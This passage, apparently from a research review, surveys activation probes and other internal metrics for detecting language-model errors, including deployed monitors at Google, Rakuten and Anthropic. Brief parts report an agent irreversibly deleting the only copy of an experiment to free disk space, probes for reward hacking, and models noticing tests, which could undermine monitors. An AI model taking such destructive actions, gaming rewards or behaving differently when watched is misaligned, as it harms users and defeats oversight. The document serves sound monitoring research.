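If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the last-token probe would catch about 79% of unassociated errors at a 10% false-positive rate, but only 28% of associated ones. The same probe showed a similar gap on a Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed also did poorly on the Llama model's associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62.

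Part of the gap comes from how the errors were sorted. The name matters less in an unassociated error than in the average correct answer, so a detector that measures attention to the name can easily separate the two. But the sorting doesn't explain the poor results on associated errors. If the activations contained a clear signal of truth, a probe trained on 1,000 of these errors should have found it. The score of 0.69 is still above chance, so Cheang and colleagues have shown a weak signal rather than none. Their last-token probe also used the final layer, which is rarely the best one, and they might have found a stronger signal at the tokens of the answer itself.

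A count of Wikipedia page views, which requires no access to the model, predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Familiarity could therefore account for most of the probes' success. Comparing errors about equally famous people would help separate familiarity from recall. A probe that measures familiarity should miss all errors about celebrities, while one that measures recall should still catch those that were guesses. Familiarity has some causal role, at least in the Claude model that Lindsey and colleagues studied.

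Associated errors were more common for popular subjects. In the group with the fewest page views, the Llama model's answers were 5% right, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The associated share of all errors rose from about 1% to 29%. If the AUROCs in the table applied unchanged, the popular group's mix of errors would lower the last-token probe's AUROC to about 0.86. The real drop would probably be larger, because within that group the probe can't benefit from the difference between popular and obscure subjects.

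Users may well ask more about famous subjects, in which case benchmarks full of obscure names would make detectors look better than they are in use. But page views don't measure what people ask a language model. The study also covers only two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and only prompts that a name or date can complete, not long answers or written reasoning.

### Associations that researchers control

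Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created the associations themselves in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined each attribute; otherwise, they chose it at random. They trained small language models on descriptions of some of these people. Several detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but all of them, including linear probes, got much worse as ρ approached 0.9.

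One reason to expect this is that if a person wasn't in the model's training data, nothing in its activations can show that the person is an exception to the surname's pattern. A detector can at best pick up that the person is unfamiliar to the model, and a strong surname pattern seems to hide even that unfamiliarity.

The same researchers tested for the effect in GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They measured association by how often the subjects of the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. If 100 articles mention the first, 50 mention the second and 30 mention both, then 120 articles mention at least one, and the score is 30/120, or 0.25. Detection worsened as this score rose, and in the highest-scoring of five groups most detectors were barely better than chance. These models are larger and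 the questions more varied than in the study by Cheang and colleagues, so the two results support each other, but co-occurrence is an indirect measure of what a model has learned.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors differently and got less clear-cut results. They rephrased each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the model as having access to the knowledge. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation and suggested that the model probably lacked the knowledge or couldn't access it. They tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more readily than confident errors. They struggled with confabulations, although internal signals were more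 informative than output signals for these errors.

The confabulations in Kim and colleagues' study probably include both unassociated errors and errors from strong false associations, since a strong false association could also survive 30 rephrasings. Their result therefore may not contradict the finding that unassociated errors are easy to detect, even though those errors also come from missing knowledge. It agrees with the study of repeated wrong answers to financial questions, where activations also beat output scores.

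Missing knowledge isn't the only cause of errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, then tested separately for knowledge of the two facts needed for the choice. For one Claude configuration, 61% of the wrong choices came on questions where it had knowledge of both facts. A detector that measures only whether the model has the relevant knowledge would have trouble with these errors. The study didn't measure activations, so this is a prediction.

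### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

If researchers know how a model reaches right answers, they can check whether it handles a new input the same way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, mainly on Llama-3-8B, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that models solve this partly by computing a position, namely whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method, called counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

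1. Find the directions in the residual stream that hold the position. The test is to copy these components from one sentence into another and check that the answer changes as expected.
2. Run the new sentence and save its position components.
3. Copy them into k other sentences that the model completes correctly. If the saved position is "first", the model should now give the first name in each.
4. Use the share of expected answers as the confidence score.

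If the model gives the expected name in 19 of 20 sentences, the score is 0.95. A low score suggests the model didn't compute the position properly, so its original answer is more likely to be wrong. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the solution. Another task asks whether an item's price falls within a range, so they changed the currency. The third task shown here is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where they added distracting text. All test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the figures are AUROCs:

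| Test | Output confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The price task shows most clearly why a high score on familiar data can mislead. The probe beat counterfactual simulation by 0.05 on familiar data, but fell behind by 0.23 when only the currency changed. In the name task, rephrasing the sentences lowered the probe's score to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions.

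Someone has to find the mechanism before this method can be used. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and their method's advantage was small. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model writes a legal memo. The method also requires running the model again for each of the k sentences.

An activation that helps cause the model's answer doesn't necessarily predict errors. Some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. On the rephrased name sentences, ordinary probes scored 0.749 on supposedly irrelevant activations and 0.665 on the causal ones.

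### Predicting errors from the angle between two concepts

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict errors on questions the model hasn't processed. They start from superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. When a question combines two concepts with similar directions, the model may confuse them.

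Take the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The researchers record one activation for "author of *1984*" and another for "birth year of George Orwell", and subtract the average activation for prompts of each type. With two concepts, their interference score is

CI = ½ |cos(angle between the two activations)|

An angle of 60° gives 0.25, and 85° gives about 0.04. For every question used, the model answered both parts correctly when asked them separately, so any error had to come from combining them.

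On these two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B failed 78.4% of the time, so random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.784. The angles gave 0.873. For OLMo-7B the area was 0.836 against a failure rate of 0.786, and for Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.699 against 0.603. The angles therefore carry some information, but little about any single question. For the Llama model, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21, which explains about 4% of the variation. The paper's much stronger correlations, above 0.85 in magnitude, come from averaging questions in groups. These group averages are good enough for choosing which types of question to test, which is the researchers' goal, but not for flagging individual answers as likely errors.

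The method also did fairly well on factual questions in other languages, where the two concepts are the fact and the language. On two further models, it beat the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen stores some facts directly in Chinese rather than combining the fact with the language.

It is much less clear whether interference causes these errors. The researchers measured the angles but didn't test whether changing them would change the errors. The result also depends on subtracting the group averages. Without that step, the correlation for the Llama model changes sign, to +0.18. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that overlapping directions interfere only if the model uses both at the same time, which can't be determined from the angle alone.

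One of Lu and colleagues' controls supports the difficulty explanation. They trained 75 small models on identical data with different random starting points, then tested how well each model's errors could be predicted from its own angles and from those of each of the other 74. If the angles mainly captured something specific to each model, its own should have ranked near the top. A model's own angles had an average rank of 42, on a scale where 75 is best and 38 is chance. The difference from chance is statistically significant, but the angles seem mostly to identify combinations that are hard for all of these models.

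### Does prediction need causation?

A detector can be useful without tracking truth, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose one measures only how familiar a subject is, and flags every question about an obscure subject. In a developer's test, the model gets 400 of 500 questions about obscure subjects wrong, and 50 of 500 about famous ones. The detector catches 400 of the 450 errors (89%) and flags 100 of the 550 right answers (18%), which many operators would accept.

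Now the operator gives the model a search tool, and errors on the obscure questions fall to 50. The detector measures familiarity as accurately as before, so it still flags all 500 obscure questions. It catches half of the errors and flags half of the right answers, which is no better than chance.

A signal closer to the cause of the errors is more likely to keep working after such a change, because it should change along with the errors. The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues adjusted when the researchers added helpful passages to the questions, so some ordinary probes capture more than familiarity. Even a causal signal may fail, since the model may solve new inputs in another way, as may have happened with the Chinese questions.

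The difficulty probe in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* could predict how much reasoning a problem would need. When the researchers pushed a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's readings in later layers changed enough to predict reasoning roughly a fifth longer or shorter, but the length of the reasoning didn't change. The probe could therefore make predictions from a direction that the model didn't seem to use, at least at that layer and strength.

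Labeling fresh answers and retraining the probe after each change may be less work for an operator than searching for a mechanism. Retraining can repair a detector that has learned the wrong pattern, but it can't help much with associated errors, because probes trained on those errors still did poorly.

### When changing the activations works

Roy and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues mostly failed to correct answers by steering, but other interventions have succeeded. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported that shifting the outputs of selected attention heads made a model's answers more truthful. The tool-choice experiments of Li and Li have better controls. On Phi-3.5-mini, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. Random and reversed directions each gained only 14, steering at the wrong layer gained 3, and directions for other types of mistake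 lost 17. These differences show that the content of the direction mattered in this model.

The researchers found an effect specific to the direction in five of the seven models they steered. A Mistral model was one of the exceptions. Steering it along the chosen direction gained 12 decisions, while the reversed direction gained 19 and random directions gained 29 on average. Without those controls, the gain of 12 would have looked like a modest success.

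One possible reason for the difference between tool choices and facts is that steering can change which option a model picks but can't supply a fact the model never learned. Results from training a model to refuse fit this explanation. After Cheang and colleagues trained the Llama model to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. But missing facts can't explain every failed correction, because Liu's steering also failed on medical questions that the model usually answered correctly.

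## What happens when internal metrics run on live systems?

Companies already run probes on requests from real users, but the deployments they have described mostly look for misuse, private data or misconduct by the model rather than ordinary mistakes. Work on factual errors is less advanced. Obeso and colleagues, for example, don't consider their detector of invented names ready for production. The existing deployments still show problems an error detector would face, such as inputs far longer than its training examples. Google and Rakuten both tested probes on messages from real users, so this evidence is closer to real use than the evidence in earlier sections, but both companies published test results, not error rates after launch.

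### Short training examples and long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from halfway through the model's layers while it processes the prompt, and don't use the answer. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short.

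Users also paste in whole code repositories. To imitate this, the researchers surrounded short requests with public code, which made the harmless test prompts more than 900,000 tokens long on average. A probe scores every token, so it needs a rule for pooling the scores into one. The simplest rule is to average them. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average:

score = Σ a(j)·v(j) / Σ a(j)

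Here v(j) is the score of token j, and a(j) is a weight that the probe computes from the token's activation. A third design applies this formula to ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. The researchers chose this design for their further tests.

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every harmless token scores −1, and a score above 0 triggers the alarm. The attention probe gives each harmful token 50 times the weight of a harmless one.

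| Pooling rule | Score, 200-token prompt | Score, 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| Highest ten-token window | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the long prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the request under both kinds of average. Using the highest window score avoids this but allows more false alarms. If each harmless window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets it off about 1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt almost always does.

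Google's results show both problems. MultiMax, another of the new designs, has several scoring units and adds up the highest token score from each.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
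| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

One MultiMax probe with more scoring units flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The window probe's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks is less certain than it looks because it rests on few misses. Judging by the percentages, the probe missed 7 of the test's 231 long attacks and Flash missed 14.

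Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations from such long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. That might be acceptable for an operator who trains one probe a year. It would be a bigger obstacle for Google's automated search, which tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at pooling by the highest score. (The search used some long prompts to judge its designs, so its success on long prompts is less of a surprise.)

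Even with better pooling, the window probe missed 26% of attacks in test conversations where the harmful intent emerged over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash. The training set contained only 41 such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design. The two attention probes in the table support this for long prompts. It is plausible for conversations too, but the main results don't compare probes trained with and without them.

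An error detector would have to process the answer as well as the prompt, and update its pooled score as the answer grows. An attention probe can do this with little computation. For each new token, it updates its weighted average score from A to A + β(v − A), where v is the new token's score and β is that token's share of the total weight so far. The operator doesn't need to store the earlier activations.

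### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

Google also combined the probe with a language model in two stages. The operator sets two thresholds for the probe's score, such as 0.1 and 0.9. The system then allows a request that scores 0.03, flags one that scores 0.97, and sends one that scores 0.4 to the language model, which decides whether to flag it. This resembles probe-based routing, except that the second model judges the request instead of answering it.

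The researchers estimate that a probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model check. If one language-model check uses 1 unit of compute, checking 100,000 requests takes 100,000 units with the language model and about 10 with the probe. Running the probe on every request and the language model on 8% of them takes about 8,010 units.

Kramár and colleagues report that sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. In an appendix, they give the share as about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. They say in the introduction that a combination can beat Flash at a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending at most 2%, so they may be referring to a different setting. The saving is large at any of these shares, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers seem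 to have chosen the best thresholds using the test data.

The share of doubtful cases also depends on the mix of requests. Live traffic contains far fewer attacks than the test did, so the operator would have to measure this share again before budgeting for the second stage.

### Recognising high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probe doesn't judge whether the output is right. They trained it only on synthetic data, for which GPT-4o invented situations and then wrote messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. The first messages relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers removed examples that a word-counting classifier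 could easily sort, along with any that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

Using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe achieved a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six outside datasets, including medical records and requests to tool-using agents. Language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed about as well but used around a million times more computation. This comparison assumes the operator is already running the Llama model.

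At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could serve as a first filter.

Some false alarms came from single words. One test message asked whether it was wrong to go through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and the probe rated it high-stakes. When the researchers deleted "emergency", the rating changed to low-stakes. Words such as "minor" in "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in a serious situation.

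Live traffic would probably be harder than these tests. The researchers had GPT-4o label the test conversations, dropped the ambiguous ones, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. Their two-stage system depends on that balance because a language model checks the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median is roughly where the probe is least sure. But if only 100 of 10,000 live conversations are high-stakes and the operator has the capacity to check 1,000, the system would check roughly numbers 4,500 to 5,500, counting from the lowest score. Nearly all of those would be low-stakes, while most of the doubtful cases would be near number 9,900. Fixed thresholds like Google's avoid this problem.

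Training the probe on labelled conversations from the intended setting helped a lot. Adding just 32 improved it, and with more it did better than the best prompted language model. But half of those conversations were high-stakes. If 1% of live conversations are high-stakes, an operator would have to read about 1,600 at random to find the 16 needed for a set of 32, so it would make sense to start with the ones an existing probe flags.

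### Filtering private data at Rakuten

The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove the information before further processing. The published account, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), is by Goodfire, the vendor that developed the filter with Rakuten, which has an interest in presenting the results well.

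Goodfire trained the filter on synthetic messages to avoid using users' private data, then tested it on real messages in English and Japanese. The filter labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Its probe uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that processes the same message, rather than from the agent's own model.

Before classifying a token, the filter passes the token's activation through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that turns the activation's 4,096 numbers into 32,768, all but a few of them zero. Each new number tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Probes that used these numbers lost less accuracy on real messages than probes that used the original activations. Most earlier studies found no such advantage, so the result surprised Goodfire and may not carry over to other tasks.

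The filter's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal information. Larger language models did about as well as the filter but cost 10 to 500 times more. But the task didn't require a probe. A fine-tuned text classifier, much smaller than the Llama model, matched the filter at marking the exact extent of each item and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for using a probe because, once the second model is running, an operator can add probes for other kinds of content at almost no extra cost. That argument is good for a company with dozens of rules to enforce but weak for one that needs a single filter.

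Goodfire avoided long inputs by splitting messages into overlapping pieces of at most 128 tokens. This works for phone numbers because they are recognisable without much context. But spotting a factual error may require comparing the text with a document thousands of tokens earlier, so an error detector often couldn't use this method.

### Translating activations into text

A probe only answers the question its developer trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method that Anthropic developed, which turns an activation into a written description. It uses two further models, both adapted from the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct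 the activation. Training rewards the first model for writing texts that make the reconstruction accurate:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstruction goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary text summaries and then penalised the model that writes the text when its style drifted too far.

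Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One problem it investigated was that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had come to represent the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A probe's score could have flagged such a response, but it wouldn't have pointed to the cause. The researchers examined only five conversations this way, whereas monitoring a deployed model could mean examining millions.

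The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore rely on general themes and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. An automatic monitor would have to do something similar to avoid raising alarms about invented details. The method also takes much more computation than a probe, because a full-sized language model has to write a description of each activation.

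References to the model suspecting a test were more common in the descriptions from evaluations than in those from real traffic. If a model's activations differ in this way between tests and real use, a detector threshold that works in a test may not work on live requests.

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for building them is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor that reads the text to find.

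The team says its target is misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) has a similar focus, describing probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a broader view in its *Technical primer* (2026). It includes mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, but warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

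### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how the operator weighs false alarms against misses. Google counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as 10 times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. Rakuten instead prioritized catching as much private data as possible.

An earlier version of Google's study weighted missed attacks one fifth as heavily as the final version did. With the earlier weighting, the window design missed 17% of short attacks and flagged 0.2% of ordinary short requests. With the final weighting, it missed 8.6% and flagged 0.7%. This change would raise false alarms from about 2,000 to about 7,000 per million harmless requests.

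The weighting also changed which detector ranked first. The window probes outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro under the earlier weighting, but both language models outperformed every probe under the final one. The paper still states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, which contradicts its main results table. Operators need to check that the weights suit their own service before they rely on a published ranking.

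### Refitting after an update

A model update changes the activations, so the operator has to refit the probe and set the threshold again. Suppose the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate, and an update raises the scores of both right and wrong answers by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. An operator who checks only the AUROC wouldn't notice, because it stays the same.

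Refitting after a model update is probably easier for a misuse probe than for an error detector. A request for help with a cyberattack keeps its label when the model changes, so Google can run the same labelled prompts through the updated model. An error detector also needs newly labelled answers from the updated model. Rakuten can update its agent's main model without refitting the probe, because the probe reads a separate model that Rakuten can leave unchanged.

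### Who can read the activations

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, so a customer of a closed model depends on the developer for access to them. In its 2026 post *J-Space, Ten Weeks On*, the security company Mitiga complained that AI developers still offered outsiders no feed of their models' internal states ten weeks after it had asked for one. Mitiga sells monitoring products and would benefit from such a feed.

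Without one, the customer's main alternative is to probe an open model that reads the closed model's text, as in *Grounding Probes*.

### Measuring errors after launch

An operator can measure a detector's precision on live traffic by reviewing a sample of its alarms. Measuring how many attacks it misses is harder, because someone has to review requests it didn't flag. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack and the detector misses a tenth of them, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find one miss. This may be one reason companies publish test results instead of live error rates, though they may also not want to tell attackers how often they would succeed.

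Misses should be easier to measure for ordinary mistakes, because these are more common. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, 150 of the 8,700 answers below the lenient threshold were wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would contain about 17 errors. Checking 1,000 answers is manageable, though reviewers would need expertise to judge answers in fields such as medicine or law.

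## Why is a predicted error so hard to connect to real harm?

An operator can sample unflagged answers to estimate how many errors a detector misses, but this doesn't measure the harm those errors cause. Searches of research papers posted since June 2025 found no study that compares an internal metric with measured losses. Mrykhin and Malykh, for example, give legal penalties as a reason to detect hallucinations, but they test their probes on datasets. Most evidence on how wrong outputs lead to losses comes from agent benchmarks, which involve no real losses, and from clinics and courts, where nobody measured activations.

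### Errors that don't spoil the task

An agent can make a mistake and still finish its task. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had three models attempt 465 research questions in two agent frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim, such as a search or a comparison. Two language models proposed possible errors, and two experts checked them. An error counted only if it affected the route to the answer, which excluded failed searches and abandoned guesses. Of the successful runs, 36.9% still contained at least one error, so a perfect detector of these errors would flag more than a third of the successful runs.

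The most common error was a gap in the evidence, but runs with such a gap failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as skipping a check or fixating early on one candidate answer. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to predict which runs will fail.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for invented tool calls, such as a command to open a file that doesn't exist, in 4,398 runs on software problems. These calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Even a perfect detector of invented calls would predict which runs fail with an AUROC of only 0.57. About 81% of all the runs failed, compared with 86% of those with an invented call.

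Many of these errors delay the agent without making it fail the task. Recovering from an invented call took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command and went on to fail. They also built a checker that uses no activations and compares each call with the actual files and packages before the call runs. Agents that received its warnings in live runs corrected 97.8% of their invented calls. On 79 affected tasks, the checker cut running time by 15.8%, but the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

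Whether a mistake matters also depends on what the agent can learn from its surroundings. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 benchmark runs. After that mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software engineering runs, where failing tests often exposed the problem, but in only 19% of runs that involved operating a computer through a terminal. An equally accurate alarm would therefore precede a failed task 28% of the time in software engineering and 81% of the time in terminal work.

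An agent can do damage even when it completes its task. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, none necessary for the task and 75% irreversible. The count is uncertain because language models judged which actions were unsafe, and the two judges often disagreed. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Presumably nobody needed that experiment, but a detector trained to predict failed tasks would have learned to treat the deletion as harmless.

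### When people check, ignore or correct the output

A wrong output may do no harm because someone notices the mistake, ignores the advice or would have been fine either way. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its detector, AI Consult, is a prompted language model that doesn't use activations, and it checks for clinicians' errors rather than a model's. It reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they can continue.

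Clinicians used an earlier version of the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often didn't follow its correct advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues then studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the newer version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

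A later randomised trial gave the alerts to 52 clinicians and withheld them from 51 others, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet. The medical reference service epocrates reports that experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 severe alerts to be safe and appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with alerts and 2.0% in the other group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

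Catching errors may still have helped patients. Only about 200 treatments failed among the trial's 9,691 patients. If the groups were equal in size and the patients independent, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates would run from about 0.4 percentage points in favour of the tool to 0.8 against it. A real reduction of a few failures per thousand patients could easily go undetected. Many patients probably also recover despite a poor decision, so preventing the error would improve their care but not the measured outcome.

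Showing people a warning can backfire. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw the model's uncertainty about individual tokens agreed with the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its errors. When shown uncertainty about relations instead, participants clicked fewer links and searched the web less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. It concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making the advice harder to use changed how much people relied on it overall, but didn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Depending on how an operator displays it, an accurate error score may therefore prevent fewer losses than one would expect from its AUROC.

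### A few errors can cause most of the loss

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 98 cost 1 each and 2 cost 500 each, for a total loss of 1,098. One detector catches 90% of the small errors and neither large one. Another catches 10% of the small errors and both large ones. If someone corrects every error the detector catches, the results are:

| Detector | Share of errors caught | Share of loss prevented |
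|---|---|---|
| Good on small errors | 88% | 8% |
| Good on large errors | 12% | 92% |

Nearly every study of internal metrics would rank the first detector higher. The calculation uses a formula for expected harm:

expected harm = Σ p(i) · u(i) · c(i)

Here p(i) is the chance that output i is wrong, u(i) is the chance that someone acts on it if it is, and c(i) is the resulting cost. To get the harm prevented, we multiply each term by d(i), the chance that the detector catches the error and someone corrects it. In the example, we know which outputs are wrong and assume that people act on all of them, so p and u are both 1 for every error. The share of the loss prevented is then

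Σ d·c / Σ c = average d + covariance(d, c) / average c

Benchmarks measure the average of d, which is the share of errors the detector catches. The second term is zero if the detector catches more harmful and less harmful errors equally often. For the first detector in the table, it is −0.80, which reduces 0.88 to 0.08.

Nobody has measured this covariance for an internal metric, but there are reasons to worry that it is negative. Probes do poorly on errors that come from a strong association, and these errors are more common for popular subjects. They may also look plausible to readers, who would then be more likely to act on them.

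The formula also affects which outputs a reviewer should check first. An answer with a 2% chance of an error that would do 500 units of harm has an expected harm of 10, while one with a 90% chance of an error that would do 1 unit has an expected harm of 0.9. A reviewer who ranks answers by error probability alone would check these two in the wrong order. An error probe doesn't measure how much harm an error would do, though a probe for high-stakes conversations might give a rough substitute.

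Rare large losses are also hard to study. Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of catching each large error in the example and still catches 90% of the small ones. In a test on the 100 errors, it would prevent 8%, 54% or 99% of the loss, depending on whether it caught none, one or both of the large ones. To observe 50 large errors, a researcher would need about 2,500 errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, that means labelling about 50,000 answers and measuring the loss from each error.

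### Why the outcome data is missing

The harm usually happens where the developer can't see it. A developer can store a model's activations, but the user's employer, a customer or a court sees what happens later. By the time the harm appears, the developer may have replaced the model, and the user may not remember which answer caused it. If nobody traces the harm to the answer, neither the developer nor the user will have a record of the outcome.

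Connecting a predicted error to harm also raises privacy problems, because a researcher would need to link the conversation to records that people have strong reason to keep private, such as medical records or legal cases. Deleting the text and keeping only the activations wouldn't fully solve this, since other models can translate activations into rough descriptions of the text.

If staff review only the answers a detector flags, the only errors they know about are ones it caught, so it appears to miss nothing. Correcting flagged answers has the opposite effect and makes the detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector flags 100 wrong answers and misses 30, and staff correct 80 of the flagged ones before anyone uses them. The remaining 50 errors cause losses, and only 20 of them were flagged. A researcher who starts from the losses would conclude that the detector catches 40% of harmful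 errors, when it caught 77% of all errors. If staff corrected every flagged answer, the detector would seem to catch no harmful errors.

People also learn from warnings. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits that would start with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, because they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. This is good for patients, but it makes a threshold and a base rate measured in the first month out of date a few months later.

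People's corrections would give an operator an easily collected but noisy record of errors. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a study of replies to patients' messages, using one clinician's reply as another's draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. If clinicians rewrite most of what their colleagues write, an edit often reflects a difference in judgement rather than a mistake in the draft.

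### Invented citations in court

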